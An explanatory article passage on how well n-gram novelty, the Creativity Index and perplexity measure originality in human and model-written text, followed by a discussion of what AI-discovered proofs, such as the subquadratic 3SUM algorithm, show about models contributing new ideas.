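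The Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues introduced, counts words instead of sequences. For a given length L, it finds the share of words that are not part of any match of at least L words. This share is called L-uniqueness. The index adds up L-uniqueness over a range of lengths, although some researchers take the average instead:

| Minimum length of a match, L | Words outside any match | L-uniqueness |
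|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 7 or more | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |

For the same sentence and corpus, the average is 0.60 for lengths 5 to 7 and 0.83 for lengths 5 to 11, so a score means little unless the researchers report the range of lengths. The method can also count near matches, which it finds by comparing the meanings of the words in two short passages.

A perplexity-based score treats a text as more original if its words are harder to predict. The predictions can come from a neural language model or from counts in a corpus. If "The moon hung over the" appears 50 times in the corpus and "harbor" follows it twice, the estimated probability of "harbor" is 0.04 and its surprisal is about 4.6 bits. Wang and colleagues prefer corpus counts for measuring novelty because a neural model's perplexity also depends on how well the model learned each part of its training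 data.

### What expert writers thought of unusual phrases

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether unusual phrases strike expert readers as creative. They took 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and had two open models, OLMo and the larger OLMo 2, write passages with similar content. They then asked 26 professional writers to judge short expressions from the human and machine passages. They collected 8,618 annotations, including those from a small follow-up with newer models. An expression counted as creative if the writer thought it was novel, made sense on its own and fit the passage, a quality the paper calls pragmaticality. They measured n-gram novelty with perplexity based on corpus counts.

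For the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, writers did not judge the expression creative in about 91% of annotations. This is weak evidence against n-gram novelty, because the writers called expressions novel in only 7% of annotations, so nearly any group of expressions would be mostly uncreative by this standard. Each increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative.

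There were also errors in the opposite direction, as about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One was "that's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised as a vivid metaphor and as foreshadowing. Its words are ordinary, and much of its effect depends on the rest of the passage.

In the machine text, an increase of one standard deviation in an expression's novelty lowered its odds of being a good fit for the passage by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo 2. In the human text, novelty made no measurable difference. A professional writer may choose a strange phrase because it suits the scene, whereas a model that samples an improbable token has to continue from it whether or not it fits.

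The follow-up, which used GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, found an effect in the same direction, but it included only five passages from each model and the result was not statistically significant. One writer thought GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" did not fit its context. Both models are more than a year old, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

### How well the scores match human judgments

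Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, compared several measures in three fields. In each field, they collected one set of texts that they treated as creative and another that they treated as uncreative. These are the average scores for the Creativity Index and perplexity:

| Creative texts and uncreative texts | Creativity Index | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human stories and model-written stories | 0.72 and 0.53 | 7.0 and 7.4 |
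| Unconventional and conventional solutions to problems | 0.76 and 0.75 | 14.0 and 14.1 |
| Accepted and rejected research papers | 0.71 and 0.71 | 8.6 and 8.5 |

Perplexity did not separate creative from uncreative texts in any field. The Creativity Index separated them only for stories, and the researchers had labeled all the human stories creative and all the model-written ones uncreative. The index may therefore have separated the stories by authorship instead of creativity. Lu, Sclar and colleagues had already shown that it detects machine text well.

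*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) supports this suspicion. People rated 100 human stories and 100 stories by five models without knowing who wrote them. Their creativity ratings did not differ significantly between human and model stories. The Creativity Index had a correlation of only 0.07 with these ratings. Perplexity had a weak negative correlation with almost every quality they rated, so people slightly preferred predictable stories.

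Perplexity did better in *CLIN* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), a study of 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. The researchers call perplexity "global originality" and multiply it by the distance between a text's meaning and the average meaning of texts on the same topic. The product correlated at 0.45 with human ratings of originality, but that correlation may come mostly from the distance in meaning, so it does not show how much perplexity contributed. All the texts were also well formed, so none had high perplexity merely from being nonsense. The researchers designed a separate check for nonsense but did not need it for their main results.

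### Adding a measure of quality

Padmakumar and colleagues proposed combining the share of unseen n-grams, o, with a quality score, q, that also runs from 0 to 1. They use the harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × o × q / (o + q)

The harmonic mean of a text's fraction of unseen n-grams and its quality is low whenever either is low, so rare wording cannot make up for nonsense. A text with 90% unseen n-grams and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with 50% and a quality of 0.5 scores 0.5. An ordinary average would give both texts 0.5.

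Under this measure, raising OLMo's temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 first improved the score and then lowered it as quality declined. The best temperature depended on the task. A moderate increase can therefore improve the score, but only because the text remains good enough.

On single lines of poetry, the tuned version of OLMo scored 0.59 for five-word sequences, compared with 0.36 for the reference lines. On creative uses of everyday objects, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.73 for the reference solutions.

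These results depend on quality scores from another language model, GPT-4o. Padmakumar and colleagues checked the scores against human ratings and found correlations between 0.53 and 0.62. However, when Tutone and colleagues tested a language model as a judge, it gave every machine-written story the maximum score for creativity, although people rated the human and machine stories about equally. A similar bias in the quality scores could distort a combined measure, even if its n-gram counts were perfect.

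### Gibberish, a paraphrase and a plain new idea

Unusual wording alone does not show that a text is original. Every measure of it would rate 200 random tokens as highly original. Requiring a text to be apt excludes such gibberish, as does multiplying the measure by a quality score.

A paraphrase of an old idea is harder to exclude. "Mend the small tear today and you will spare yourself a long evening with the needle" shares no long sequence of words with "a stitch in time saves nine". It makes sense and gives sound advice, so it meets the requirement of aptness, but its idea is the same as the proverb's. New wording therefore does not show that the text as a whole is new.

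Counting near matches helps detect close paraphrases. When Lu, Sclar and colleagues included them, the human advantage over models in novel writing grew from 52% to 103%. A method that compares short passages would still miss a familiar plot with new characters and a new setting.

Paraphrasing can also raise one originality score while lowering another. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured the perplexity of personal narratives under GPT-2 before and after three chatbots rewrote them. The rewrites were more predictable, with average perplexity falling by 22.6% for GPT-5.4, 9.4% for Claude Sonnet and 4.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rewrite can also remove matches with earlier writing, which raises its n-gram novelty. It would then score as more original by n-gram novelty but less original by perplexity, although the story had not changed.

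Conversely, a plain sentence can express a new idea. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a maternity clinic in Vienna wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining patients, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Most doctors at the time saw no reason to do this. But the sentence "Doctors should wash their hands before examining a patient" would have been scored as unoriginal by perplexity even in 1847, because it contains only everyday words in an ordinary order.

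Measuring originality properly would require a reference distribution over ideas, and nobody has one for open-ended writing. Comparing meanings, as Modarres and colleagues do, is a step toward building one. Otherwise, someone who knows the subject has to judge whether anyone has had the idea before.

### AI proofs of open problems

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, experts can often make that judgment with confidence. One example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the standard method takes time proportional to n². Decades of research had produced only slightly faster methods, none of which lowered the exponent below 2. Researchers hypothesized that no method could, and used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

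*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows as n^1.9992. It also refuted a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest paths between every pair of points in a network. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

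The result has little practical use so far. For a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would reduce the number of steps by only about 1%, and the method's enormous fixed overhead would outweigh this gain. The result is valuable because it overturned a belief that many other results depended on.

This case avoids the main weaknesses of the argument from unusual wording:

- **The target was fixed in advance.** Researchers had stated the problem long before the model solved it, so nobody could have chosen the goal to fit the output.
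- **Anyone with the right training can check the proof.** Its correctness does not depend on taste, and gibberish would fail the check.
- **There was no earlier proof to copy.** A published proof would have refuted one of the central hypotheses of the field, and specialists would hardly have missed it. An unpublished proof in the training data is possible in principle, but there is no sign of one.

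A model that could only repeat or reword existing solutions would have had almost no chance of producing a correct proof. The proof is therefore strong evidence that the model contributed something historically new. This conclusion does not require knowing the proof's generation probability or how unusual its wording was.

A second version of the proof shows how little the wording matters in judging originality. Karingula and Lovett, who also worked with AI agents, gave a shorter argument with weaker exponents in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026). They claim credit for a new multiplication rule and a simpler way of counting steps, but credit the central idea to Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper. A count of unseen n-grams could still rate both papers as equally original.

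The idea combined old material with a new step. The algorithm starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The new step is to carry out only the parts of the calculation needed for the requested entries of the result, and to prove that those parts are few enough. Known methods for converting one problem into another then extend the saving to 3SUM.

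A combination of known results can still be new, and human mathematicians build proofs from earlier results too. This combination was also hard to find. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which said that certain functions made of polynomials can always be reversed by other polynomials. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains that the counterexample was hard to find but that any mathematician can check it by hand.

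The number of failed attempts matters less for a counterexample than for a poem picked from fifty drafts, because a counterexample is valid even if the model produced a million wrong ones first. The failures do matter for judging how reliably the model solves such problems.

In *Claude’s Cycles* (Knuth, 2026), the computer scientist Donald Knuth reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, and calls the result an advance in "creative problem solving". The problem came up while Knuth was writing a new volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*, so a solution was unlikely to be in the training data, though someone may have solved an equivalent problem under another name. Far fewer people had tried to solve it than 3SUM, so its solution is weaker evidence of exceptional ability.

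A finished proof does not show which steps came from the model and which from the person guiding it. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician quoted by The Next Web, cautioned that the Jacobian result had taken more than a one-line prompt and that searching for such a counterexample requires real insight. Prompts, intermediate outputs and records of failed attempts would be better evidence of what the model contributed.

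They also do not settle whether the model is creative in the way a person is. Tutone and colleagues note that philosophers can reach opposite conclusions depending on how they define creativity. A model's output can be as creative as a human's if only the finished work counts, but a correct proof is not enough if creativity also requires a certain kind of process or creator.

A model's success in mathematics is also weak evidence that its other writing is original. A model searching for a proof has a clear goal and a strict test of success, which a short story lacks. The model that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis might still write a story with a familiar plot, and readers would have to compare it with earlier fiction to find out.
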